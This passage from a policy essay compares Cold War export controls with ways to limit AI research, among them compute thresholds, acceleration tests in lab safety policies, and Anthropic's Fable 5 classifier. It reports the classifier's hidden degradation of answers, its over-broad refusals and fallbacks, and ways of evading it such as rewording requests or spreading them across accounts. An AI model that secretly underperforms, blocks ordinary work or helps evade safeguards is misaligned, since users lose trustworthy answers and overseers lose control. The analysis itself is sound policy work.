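A government could instead restrict the experiments that produce new algorithms, but many of these experiments need little equipment. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in the initial training of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the original papers to estimate the total computing operations in each innovation's experiments and the power of the hardware. About half the innovations needed less powerful hardware than eight H100s, Nvidia's AI chips. About half also needed fewer total operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language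 model.

One of these innovations was the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its inventors published it in 2017, having trained their models on one machine with eight older chips. It was probably the closest thing on the list to a revolutionary advance, and a rule against releasing such advances works only if someone recognises them before they are published.

A quarter of the innovations took almost no computing in total. Many of these do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some still need a lot of hardware for a short time. The experiments for ZeRO, a method of spreading training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A cap of eight chips would have blocked ZeRO, but a cap on total operations would not have.

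Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. Enforcement would also be hard, since a cluster of about eight H100s is small enough to be "effectively undetectable", according to Scher (2026) in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

The main reply is that a new idea still has to be tested at scale. Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that a method helps larger models. Scher cites engineers who report that many ideas work in small experiments but scale poorly. He also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depend on the scale of training. A team with eight chips may therefore not know that its idea is valuable until it tests the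 idea on a cluster large enough to attract attention.

Experiments are also getting bigger. The hardware used to develop each innovation has roughly doubled every year, and if that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level, which is at most a tenth of the hardware used to train frontier models in 2025, might slow progress. But researchers under a cap would adapt. They could run smaller experiments, give up on failures sooner and look for methods that need less compute.

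Both sides could be right. A chip limit would probably do little to stop people from having new ideas, but it would make it much harder to find out which ones work in the largest models. That would slow the frontier companies most, since they depend on large tests.

Restrictions could also apply to researchers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. He guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. Automation would undermine such a ban, because officials can keep track of tens of thousands of specialists, but anyone with a capable model can run copies of it to do the research instead.

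### What US law allows

The Commerce Department used export law in June because the law lets it impose a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export law as unprecedented.

It may also have been unlawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Someone who uses a model over the internet sees its answers but not its weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology is not a release.

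The rules on foreigners inside the country exempt finished software, even though engineers can work backwards from it to the source code. That exemption would weaken any argument by the department that access to a model amounts to release because users can distil the model from its answers. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring foreigners' remote access under export law, but it would not cover a company's American employees.

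*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines two domestic controls. Under approval rules, a company would have to show that a model is safe before training it, releasing its weights or selling access to it. Drug companies already need similar permission to sell a new medicine. Under classification, the government would make certain research findings secret, even if it had not paid for the work. The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which makes new nuclear weapons research secret from the moment it exists.

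Free-speech law is the main obstacle to classification. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the status of weights is unclear but recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections.

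A ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject, because a court order could no longer keep the information secret. Mark and Scher add that the government had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb could do, but has no comparable evidence for the worst predictions about AI.

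Approval rules have a better chance in court. Judges accept licensing schemes that affect speech if the standards are clear, decisions come promptly, applicants can appeal to a court, and the government has to justify any refusal. A limit on how a company uses AI in its own experiments might be even easier to defend, because it restricts what the company does more than what it publishes.

The bigger problem for approval rules is that in 2025 no federal agency had the authority to license frontier models. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, the Supreme Court has required agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress before they decide questions of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher are certain that AI licensing is such a question. They also reject the Defense Production Act as too risky a legal basis for licensing. President Biden used it for an order on AI, but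 Congress wrote it to secure supplies of critical goods.

A new agency would also struggle to keep up with AI progress. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and a second review 90 more. Together, these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. At METR's latest doubling rate, the length of task that AI models can handle would roughly quadruple in that time. Congress could exempt the agency from most of these steps, and an agency can sometimes skip public comment if it shows good cause.

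Washington has not settled on either route. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the White House explicitly barred mandatory licensing in an executive order shortly before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. The administration then completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models, which the Center for American Progress considers voluntary in name only. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that the administration had not released the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

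### Whether the chance to act could lapse

Some control points may stop working if governments wait. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to, and sorts them by how hard they would be to reverse. Governments that refuse inspections can change their minds. Recovering chips from thousands of unknown owners would be difficult. Better algorithms, or a model that can automate AI research, would be almost impossible to undo once developed.

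Until dangerous models exist, inspectors can concentrate on the large data centres where companies might train them. Once they do, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run a stolen copy. Barnett therefore recommends that governments take some relatively cheap steps now, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips.

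The argument's weakness is its timing. Barnett accepts that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early. But the same reasoning would have applied five years ago, and it doesn't show how much governments should give up to keep their options open. It is a good reason to find out where the chips are, which is cheap and useful for other reasons, but a much weaker reason to ban research immediately. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, some of whose staff have proposed an international halt.

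The concern is still reasonable. Models already do a growing share of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, so one of the developments Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse may be close.

### Matching the control to the aim

The best control point depends on the aim. In the table, "access" means outsiders' use of a running model, and "research" means what a company may do with its own models and chips. The order reflects a judgement, especially in the middle places, about how much each control would contribute and how hard it would be to evade.

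| Aim | Control points, most useful first | Reason for the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Deny a rival a capability | Weights, chips, access, algorithms, research | One stolen copy can hand over the whole capability |
| Delay a rival | Chips, weights, access, algorithms, research | A shortage of chips outlasts a leak of software |
| Restrain developers with weak safeguards | Research, chips, weights, access, algorithms | Approval rules can depend on how each developer works |
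| Slow everyone | Chips, research, algorithms, access, weights | Officials can count chips, and large tests need many of them |

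## Drawing the technical line and keeping it current

A control list specifies which machine tools are restricted by features that people can measure, such as how many axes a machine can move at once, because nobody at a port can check a crate against a worry such as "this might help the Soviet navy". These measurements are only proxies for the danger, and they tend to become less accurate as technology changes.

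### Machine tools: type, axes and accuracy

Early in the Cold War, export control lists mostly named kinds of machine. One schedule of restricted exports covered all grinders, all jig borers, which make very accurately placed holes, and machines specially designed to bore the compressor cases of jet engines. It covered some common machines only above a certain size. Planers, which cut long flat surfaces, were on the list if they could take a workpiece 72 inches wide or 20 feet long.

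The controls used a machine's type as a sign of its purpose. For example, few companies bore jet-engine compressor cases except those that make the engines. Size was a rough sign that a machine could make large parts for aircraft, ships or heavy weapons. Neither criterion measured quality, so a rule covering every grinder would treat a workshop machine for sharpening drills the same as one that finishes bearings for a missile's guidance system.

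Numerical control gave officials a better measure, the number of axes a machine could move along at once. By the early 1980s, CoCom's rules generally let members sell the Soviet Union computer-controlled machines that moved along two axes at once, but not three or more. Two axes are enough to turn a shaft on a lathe, but a propeller blade needs more. Toshiba Machine therefore described its nine-axis propeller mills as two-axis lathes when it applied for a licence.

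Later entries combined the number of axes with positioning accuracy, which is roughly how closely the tool reaches the position the controller specifies. Accuracy was a proxy for the ability to make parts that fit together precisely. In 1996 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser group that succeeded CoCom, listed lathes that could move two or more axes at once and position the tool to better than 6 micrometres, less than a tenth of the width of a typical hair. It listed milling machines that could move five axes at once regardless of their accuracy. The entries also covered machines sold without a controller if the manufacturer's specification allowed the buyer to add one.

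The 6-micrometre figure for lathes lasted about a decade. Mechanical accuracy improved slowly enough for officials to keep up.

### How the lists grew and shrank

*Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* (1987), from a National Academies panel that studied American export controls, concluded that nobody could draw a definitive line between critical and harmless technology. Officials still had to draw a line somewhere, though people disagreed about what counted as military help. One official might restrict only weapons parts, while another might add computer-controlled production lines, even for harmless goods. A third might restrict subsidised grain, because it freed Soviet resources for the army.

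The panel thought the Bucy report's criteria were sound in theory but not always useful in practice. It tried to devise better ones and gave up. It advised restricting technologies with easily identified military uses and keeping the list short.

Lists grew partly because officials had little reason to remove anything. An official who dropped an item that later turned up in a Soviet missile would be blamed, but nobody was blamed for a lost sale of memory chips. The panel asked the Pentagon why some low-level chips were still on the American list and received no answer. A 1985 law required the government to drop an item if foreign suppliers outside CoCom sold it and diplomacy failed to stop them within 18 months. In four years, the responsible office completed 20 assessments, and only three led to even preliminary decisions to drop controls. In practice, the Pentagon had acquired a veto that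 the law had never given it.

The large cuts came from political change. CoCom's members shortened the lists in 1954 and 1958, when European governments wanted more trade with the East. After the Berlin Wall fell, the members replaced the industrial list with a "core list" about half as long, which took effect in 1991. They built it from scratch, so officials had to justify each item they included, which is a much better way to shorten a list than asking the same officials to justify each removal.

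### The computer-speed limit

Computers improved much faster than lathes. In the 1990s, officials rated them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from the processors' specifications. From 1996, an American company needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a country such as China or Russia. The limit for military buyers there was 2,000 MTOPS.

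Ordinary products soon reached these speeds. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop computer as so fast that the US government classed it as a supercomputer. By 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the civilian limit of 1996 and equivalent to doubling about every 15 months.

Raising the number did not solve the second problem, which was that a buyer could purchase dozens of computers below the limit and link them with ordinary network cables. NASA engineers had built such a cluster from 16 personal computers in 1994. The rule measured each computer separately, even though the buyer's computing power depended on how many it connected. In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a measure that gave more weight to the processors typical of supercomputers. The new measure was better at distinguishing supercomputers from office machines, but it still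 did not count what a buyer might assemble later.

Manufacturers can also use a precise limit as a guide to designing products that avoid it, as Nvidia did with AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia reduced the speed of data exchange and sold the resulting H800 to China, where DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-V3. In October 2023 officials dropped the data-exchange criterion and restricted the H800 too.

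### The intrusion-software entry

In December 2013, Wassenaar's members tried to restrict the kind of spyware that companies sell to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" by its behaviour, as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a computer's defences, and then either takes or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. They controlled the products used to create, deliver and operate such software, and the technology for developing it.

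Security researchers do much the same things for good reasons. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a small program that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real. Under the new entry, sending the details to a foreign software company could require a licence. When the US Commerce Department proposed to adopt the entry in 2015, it received more than 200 comments, many from alarmed security companies and researchers. The United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate, and in December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks.

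The MTOPS threshold was reasonable at first but went out of date. The intrusion entry was faulty from the start, because attackers and defenders use the same techniques for different purposes. Limits on AI research could have both problems.

### Training compute as a line

The simplest line for AI is the number of operations used to train a model. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 poses "systemic risk". These laws impose duties such as reporting and risk assessment but do not limit research. At typical efficiency, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 30,000 H100 chips for 100 days.

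In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually guessed too high. backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform* that the company later clarified that the figure included training after the initial stage. backslashN considered this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring the largest clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

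Even with that qualification, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed some frontier models, and it will miss more each year as algorithms improve. At the rate of improvement Lermen estimates, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 3.5 × 10^25 in a year.

Officials had to keep raising the MTOPS limit to avoid restricting office computers. They would instead have to lower a compute limit, by a factor of nearly three each year, to keep covering the same capability. Each reduction would extend the restrictions to more companies and eventually universities, many of them doing nothing dangerous.

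The count also depends on which operations officials include. For example, a company might train a small model on the answers of a large one and report only the operations it used for the small one. Officials also have to decide whether to count the operations used in failed runs and in generating training data with AI.

### How well a model predicts text

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposes a measure closer to capability, which is a model's loss in pretraining (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the initial training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. Pachocki argues that progress on this measure drives most new abilities, so companies could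 use it to set common limits. These limits would also cover a developer who reached a dangerous level with little compute.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that comparing companies is difficult. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. A company that divides the passage into 130 tokens reports an average loss of 0.77 per token, while one that divides it into 200 reports 0.50. Companies could fix this by averaging over letters instead, provided they all use the same test passages.

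A more serious drawback is that models gain much of their skill after pretraining. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore keep improving its models' research skills while staying above the minimum loss.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest that a developer could also cheat by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They support a limit on perplexity but think other pacing proposals are better, including the plan to move compute out of capabilities research, which Larsen co-wrote.

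### Acceleration as a line

Several companies have set thresholds based on what AI does to the pace of research. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, contains two tests. A model meets the first if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second has several conditions:

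- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the normal rate.
- The comparison is with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate over at least three model generations before AI contributed much.
- AI automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, so together they give a 9-fold gain. At twice that rate, the gain in one year is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

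This is much harder to reach than doubling the productivity of researchers. If compute still grows threefold, a combined gain of 81-fold requires algorithms to improve 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. In Cotra's simple model, research labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress without more compute takes about nine times as much labour. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant doubled progress, not doubled productivity, after readers found the earlier wording ambiguous.

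The July revision dealt with another ambiguity. If the supply of chips stopped growing and AI sped up research just enough to keep overall progress steady, AI might be doing most of the research. Anthropic would still not consider the threshold crossed, because the trend might just continue. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement, but it would be a poor trigger for a law meant to limit automation itself. Anthropic has changed its thresholds for automated research four times since introducing them in October 2024, and acknowledges that the current one "has proven difficult to operationalize".

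The result is also hard to measure. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 is well inside that range. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how much depended on small differences. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version of the same document, it gave an estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the company's July models might already have crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

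Asking researchers how much AI helps them is quicker but less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman AI research scientist, or if it produces a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026,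 still reports tests for the High level.

OpenAI's fivefold line is far beyond Anthropic's twofold one. In Cotra's simple model, with compute growing as in Anthropic's example, reaching it would take roughly 81 times as much research labour, compared with nine times for Anthropic's. Such an extreme extrapolation is not a forecast, but a company could automate a great deal before reaching OpenAI's line. The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* adds that OpenAI judges its own compliance and has not defined a generation of improvement. It proposes a halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours. If two months means about 330 working hours, models on the present trend would reach that limit in about 13 months. To measure a two-month horizon directly, METR would have to find tasks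 that take skilled people months.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also had two levels. AI reaches one when it substantially accelerates AI progress over historical rates. It reaches the other when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Only six of the policies covered automated AI research, and Meta's and xAI's were among those that did not.

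Crossing one of these lines does not necessarily stop research. Anthropic plans stronger security, fuller records of its AI development and outside review. It promises to delay development only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors.

### Limits on types of task

A government could instead list the research activities that AI may not do, or may do only with a person's approval. This comes closest to what people want to limit, but it has the same problem as the intrusion-software entry, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

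Dean and Larsen's proposal to limit capabilities research shows how such a line might work. A company would log every job on its chips, including who or what started it, and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms, training more capable models, and creating or filtering training data. Projects that improve both safety and capabilities count as capabilities work. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

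Dean and Larsen admit that a precise definition is hard to write. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can hide large improvements on the permitted side. Their broad definition makes that harder, but it would also restrict a good deal of safety research.

Another option is to measure how much of the research AI leads, one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which would be an awkward basis for a legal limit on what those models may do.

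### One model, three lines

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations. Its models have been improving 1.8 times as fast (plausible range 1.4 to 2.5) as in the best period before automation, and AI is probably the main cause. The new model chooses and starts 40% of the company's experiments on training methods, without anyone approving each one.

The table applies three possible rules to it. The revision intervals are rough judgements.

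| Line | Result | Who would measure it | How often it would need revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 10^26 training operations | Allowed | The company, with checks by an auditor or its cloud provider | About every six months, as algorithms improve |
| Progress no more than twice the earlier rate because of AI | Unclear | Outside evaluators with access to internal data | With each model generation, as old tests become too easy |
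| A person must approve each capabilities experiment | Forbidden | The company, with an auditor who can read its logs | At least yearly, and whenever research methods change |

The model falls below the compute line because the company used efficient algorithms. The acceleration line is inconclusive because the estimate is below 2 but its range extends above 2. Only the task line covers the activity itself, and the company could get around it by having an employee approve hundreds of experiments a day without reading them.

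Suppose another company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only to answer customers' questions. The other two lines allow this model, but the compute line forbids it even though it contributes nothing to automated research.

Each line fails in a different way, so they are more useful together. A low compute threshold could determine which companies have to keep logs. A task rule could set the actual limit, and signs of acceleration could prompt a closer inspection. The compute threshold would then matter less when it went out of date, because a company that crossed it would face more paperwork rather than a ban.

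All three would need revision much more often than CoCom's lists, which members traditionally reviewed every three or four years. At METR's latest doubling rate, the length of tasks AI can handle would grow about a thousandfold in three years. A law could set an expiry date for each number, so officials would have to justify keeping it.

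## Separating permitted from forbidden uses

If a government bans the sale of a milling machine because it could cut submarine propellers, merchant shipyards lose a useful machine and the manufacturer loses an order. End-use control seems to avoid both losses. It allows a sale or a service only for stated purposes, so a merchant shipyard can buy the machine as long as it makes nothing for the navy.

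End-use control becomes more attractive the more uses a tool has. Hardly anyone outside the armed forces needs a missile guidance system, so a ban on selling one barely affects civilians. A ban on good lathes, or on AI models that write software, would affect many harmless users for each dangerous one. But the tool is the same whatever it makes, so end-use control works only if someone can find out what the buyer does with it.

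### Licences, promises and visits

A manufacturer that wanted to sell a listed machine tool to the Soviet bloc applied to its own government for a licence. The application named the machine, the buyer, the factory where it would be installed and the work it would do. The buyer, usually a state trading organisation, signed a statement confirming the end use. Officials then judged whether the stated use was plausible, for example whether a tractor factory needed such an accurate mill. They could attach conditions, such as a simpler controller or regular visits by the seller's engineers.

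Sales within the West needed paperwork too, because a dealer could import a machine and then send it on to Moscow. The importer's government certified that the machine would not leave the country without permission, and could later confirm that it had arrived. These documents recorded where a machine went, but not what it was used to make.

The value of the buyer's end-use statement depended on whether the buyer kept to it. The trading organisation, the shipyard and the navy all belonged to the same state, which could change the yard's work whenever it liked. The Bucy panel therefore put little trust in end-use statements.

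Visits helped a little, since an engineer could see whether the machine was still there. But a mill can cut a cargo ship's propeller on the day of the visit and a submarine's the following week. To find out what the machine had made between visits, the engineer would have needed its control programs and production records, which the factory could hide or alter. Visitors who worked for the seller also had a reason not to inspect closely, because their employer wanted more orders. If they did find a violation, the seller could withhold spare parts, but nobody could take the machine back.

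Even a truthful statement about how equipment would be used could fail to prevent military use. In the 1970s the United States licensed equipment for a huge Soviet truck factory on the Kama River. The factory made trucks, as promised, and the Soviet army used some of them when it invaded Afghanistan in 1979. American officials had approved the production of trucks but had not controlled who would receive them.

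A later sale had stricter licence conditions. In 1994, just after CoCom ended, the United States let the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas sell used machine tools to a Chinese state company. The licences specified that the machines would go to a new centre in Beijing to make parts for airliners. The centre never opened, and six of the machines went to a factory in Nanchang that also built military aircraft and missiles. The violation was easy to recognise because the licences named a place, but by then the machines were in Nanchang. Some manufacturers have since fitted machines with sensors that lock them if anyone moves them. These sensors can enforce a condition on where a machine is used, but they can't detect whether it is making a permitted or a forbidden part.

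A company that sells access to an AI model is in a much better position than any of these manufacturers, because it can check each job and refuse to do it. Developers have still relied heavily on customers' promises. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use its models to build competing AI systems, and that the company called this standard in the industry. OpenAI and Google have had similar terms. These terms are the AI equivalent of end-use statements. In June 2026, Anthropic tried to enforce its terms automatically.

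### The limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which the company gave only to a small number of trusted partners. Fable differs from Mythos in having extra safeguards. Most of these are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for requests on particular subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for both models, lists four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work that could accelerate frontier AI development.

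The fourth subject concerns automated AI research. Anthropic gave three examples of requests it wanted to limit: building the systems that prepare and run pretraining, building the infrastructure that spreads training across many chips, and designing AI chips. It said the safeguard should not affect the vast majority of AI development and research.

The company gave several reasons. It was worried about speeding up AI development in general, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. It was particularly worried about helping developers whose systems might be as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms already prohibited the use of Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also restrain customers who ignored the terms. A spokesperson later cited national security as well, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. For example, the company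 did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their chips and so erode an American advantage.

In the first version, Anthropic planned to enforce this limit in secret. A user who asked about a dangerous virus would get an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, along with a notice of the switch. A user who asked for help with frontier AI development would get no notice. Fable would go on answering, but less well. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording, which names three possible methods:

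- Prompt modification changes the text of the request before the model processes it.
- Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small set of weights, which the company can then apply to selected requests.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in a million, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

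Weakening a model in one subject without side effects was hard. In early prototypes, the weakening made the model fail repeatedly in its reasoning, which Anthropic, which studies whether its models might have something like welfare, recorded as apparent distress. Anthropic found no increase in apparent distress in the version it launched.

### The reversal

Readers found the description of the hidden limit, on page 13 of a 319-page document, within hours. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the limit "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Lambert, who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user is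 "categorically misaligned". He also wondered why Anthropic had not used an open classifier, as it had for the other subjects.

Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would do so, and revised the system card on 11 June. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now went to the latest Opus model, and the user saw a notice each time. Developers using the model through its programming interface got a refusal with a reason, and could choose to have a weaker model answer automatically instead.

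Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation, which was that people can probe a visible safeguard. An evader can learn from each refusal which wording the classifier catches, so the classifier must also catch rewordings, and that takes time to get right. A hidden safeguard gives no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, release the model sooner and block fewer innocent requests by mistake.

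That reasoning is sound, but it leaves out the users whose answers the safeguard never altered. If a mill cut slightly crooked whenever it detected a submarine propeller, without alerting the operator, every honest shipyard would have to measure every blade. Similarly, anyone doing machine-learning work with Fable would have had to wonder whether a bad answer was an ordinary mistake or a deliberate one. The hidden limit was also in some tension with Anthropic's own safety analysis, because in the same system card the company assesses the risk that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers.

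It is unclear whether the limit still exists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, names biology and cybersecurity in its summary of safeguards, and its introduction no longer has a section on new safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, describes safeguards in the same two subjects. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also finds that the two models differ primarily in those areas. None of this shows that Anthropic dropped the limit on AI development, since the same classifier could apply to both models or get less attention. Customers who build training systems should not have to infer the rule from what a summary leaves out.

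### How many honest users a classifier stops

Forbidden requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can stop more honest users than dishonest ones. Suppose a developer receives a million requests, each from a different person, and 300 are for forbidden AI research. The figure of 300 is based on Anthropic's estimate of affected traffic, some of which may have been innocent. Suppose also that the classifier catches 90% of the forbidden requests, or 270.

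The other 999,700 people have done nothing wrong. The classifier's false-positive rate, the share of honest requests it flags by mistake, determines how many of them it stops.

| False-positive rate | Honest users stopped | Honest users stopped for each forbidden use caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,997 | 37 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 3.7 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 0.4 |

A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would stop about 37 honest users for each forbidden use it caught, so about 97% of the people it stopped would be innocent. To stop no more honest users than forbidden ones, it would need a false-positive rate below 0.03%. The ratio gets worse as the forbidden use gets rarer. If only 30 requests in a million were forbidden, a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate would still stop 37 honest users for each forbidden use it caught.

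The example also shows what Anthropic gave up by making the limit visible. If Anthropic had to broaden a classifier to catch rewordings, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.01% to 0.1%, ten times as many honest users would lose access. Anthropic's original estimate covered everything the hidden safeguard affected, so if the estimate was right, that safeguard's false-positive rate can't have been much above 0.03%. The revised section on safeguards gives no equivalent figure for the visible version, but Anthropic acknowledges there that it prioritized robustness and coverage to launch quickly, and promises to make the classifiers more precise.

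Fable's other classifiers show how broadly a restriction could apply. The day after the launch, a writer at Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and was downgraded to a weaker model. Anthropic's early data, quoted by Interconnects, showed fallbacks in less than 5% of sessions, though that could still mean nearly one session in twenty. On Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks, Fable triggered a safety refusal in 20.9% of trials, and Opus 4.8 took over the rest of the task. Some of those tasks may have involved real security work, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

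A large share of such mistakes may be avoidable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A cut of that size in the first row of the table could reduce the number of honest users stopped for each forbidden use caught from 37 to about five, provided the classifier still caught all 270 forbidden uses.

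The harm from each mistake depends on what happens to the request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* justifies the burden on legitimate users on the grounds that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic also reduced that burden by sending blocked requests to a weaker model. The weaker model may answer easy questions just as well, but it does considerably worse on hard work. On the Diamond set of FrontierCode, a software benchmark, Fable scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%.

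A provider could separate honest from forbidden use better by looking at each customer's requests over time than by judging each request alone. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of honest requests, catches 90% of forbidden ones, and makes errors independently. A programmer who sends 1,000 honest requests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, but will rarely have more than two. Someone who sends 20 forbidden requests will have about 18 flagged. The provider could tolerate isolated flags and investigate accounts that have many. But errors are not really independent, and a university researcher who studies distributed training may trigger the classifier all day for harmless reasons. A company that wants to evade the classifier can also spread its requests over many accounts.

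Purpose is even harder to determine than subject. The code that helps a thousand chips exchange data during training may be much the same for a weather model and a frontier language model. A classifier that sees only the code may not be able to tell which it is for, just as an engineer looking at a mill may not be able to tell what it will be used to make. Asking the customer means relying on their word again.

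### Objections to limiting only outsiders

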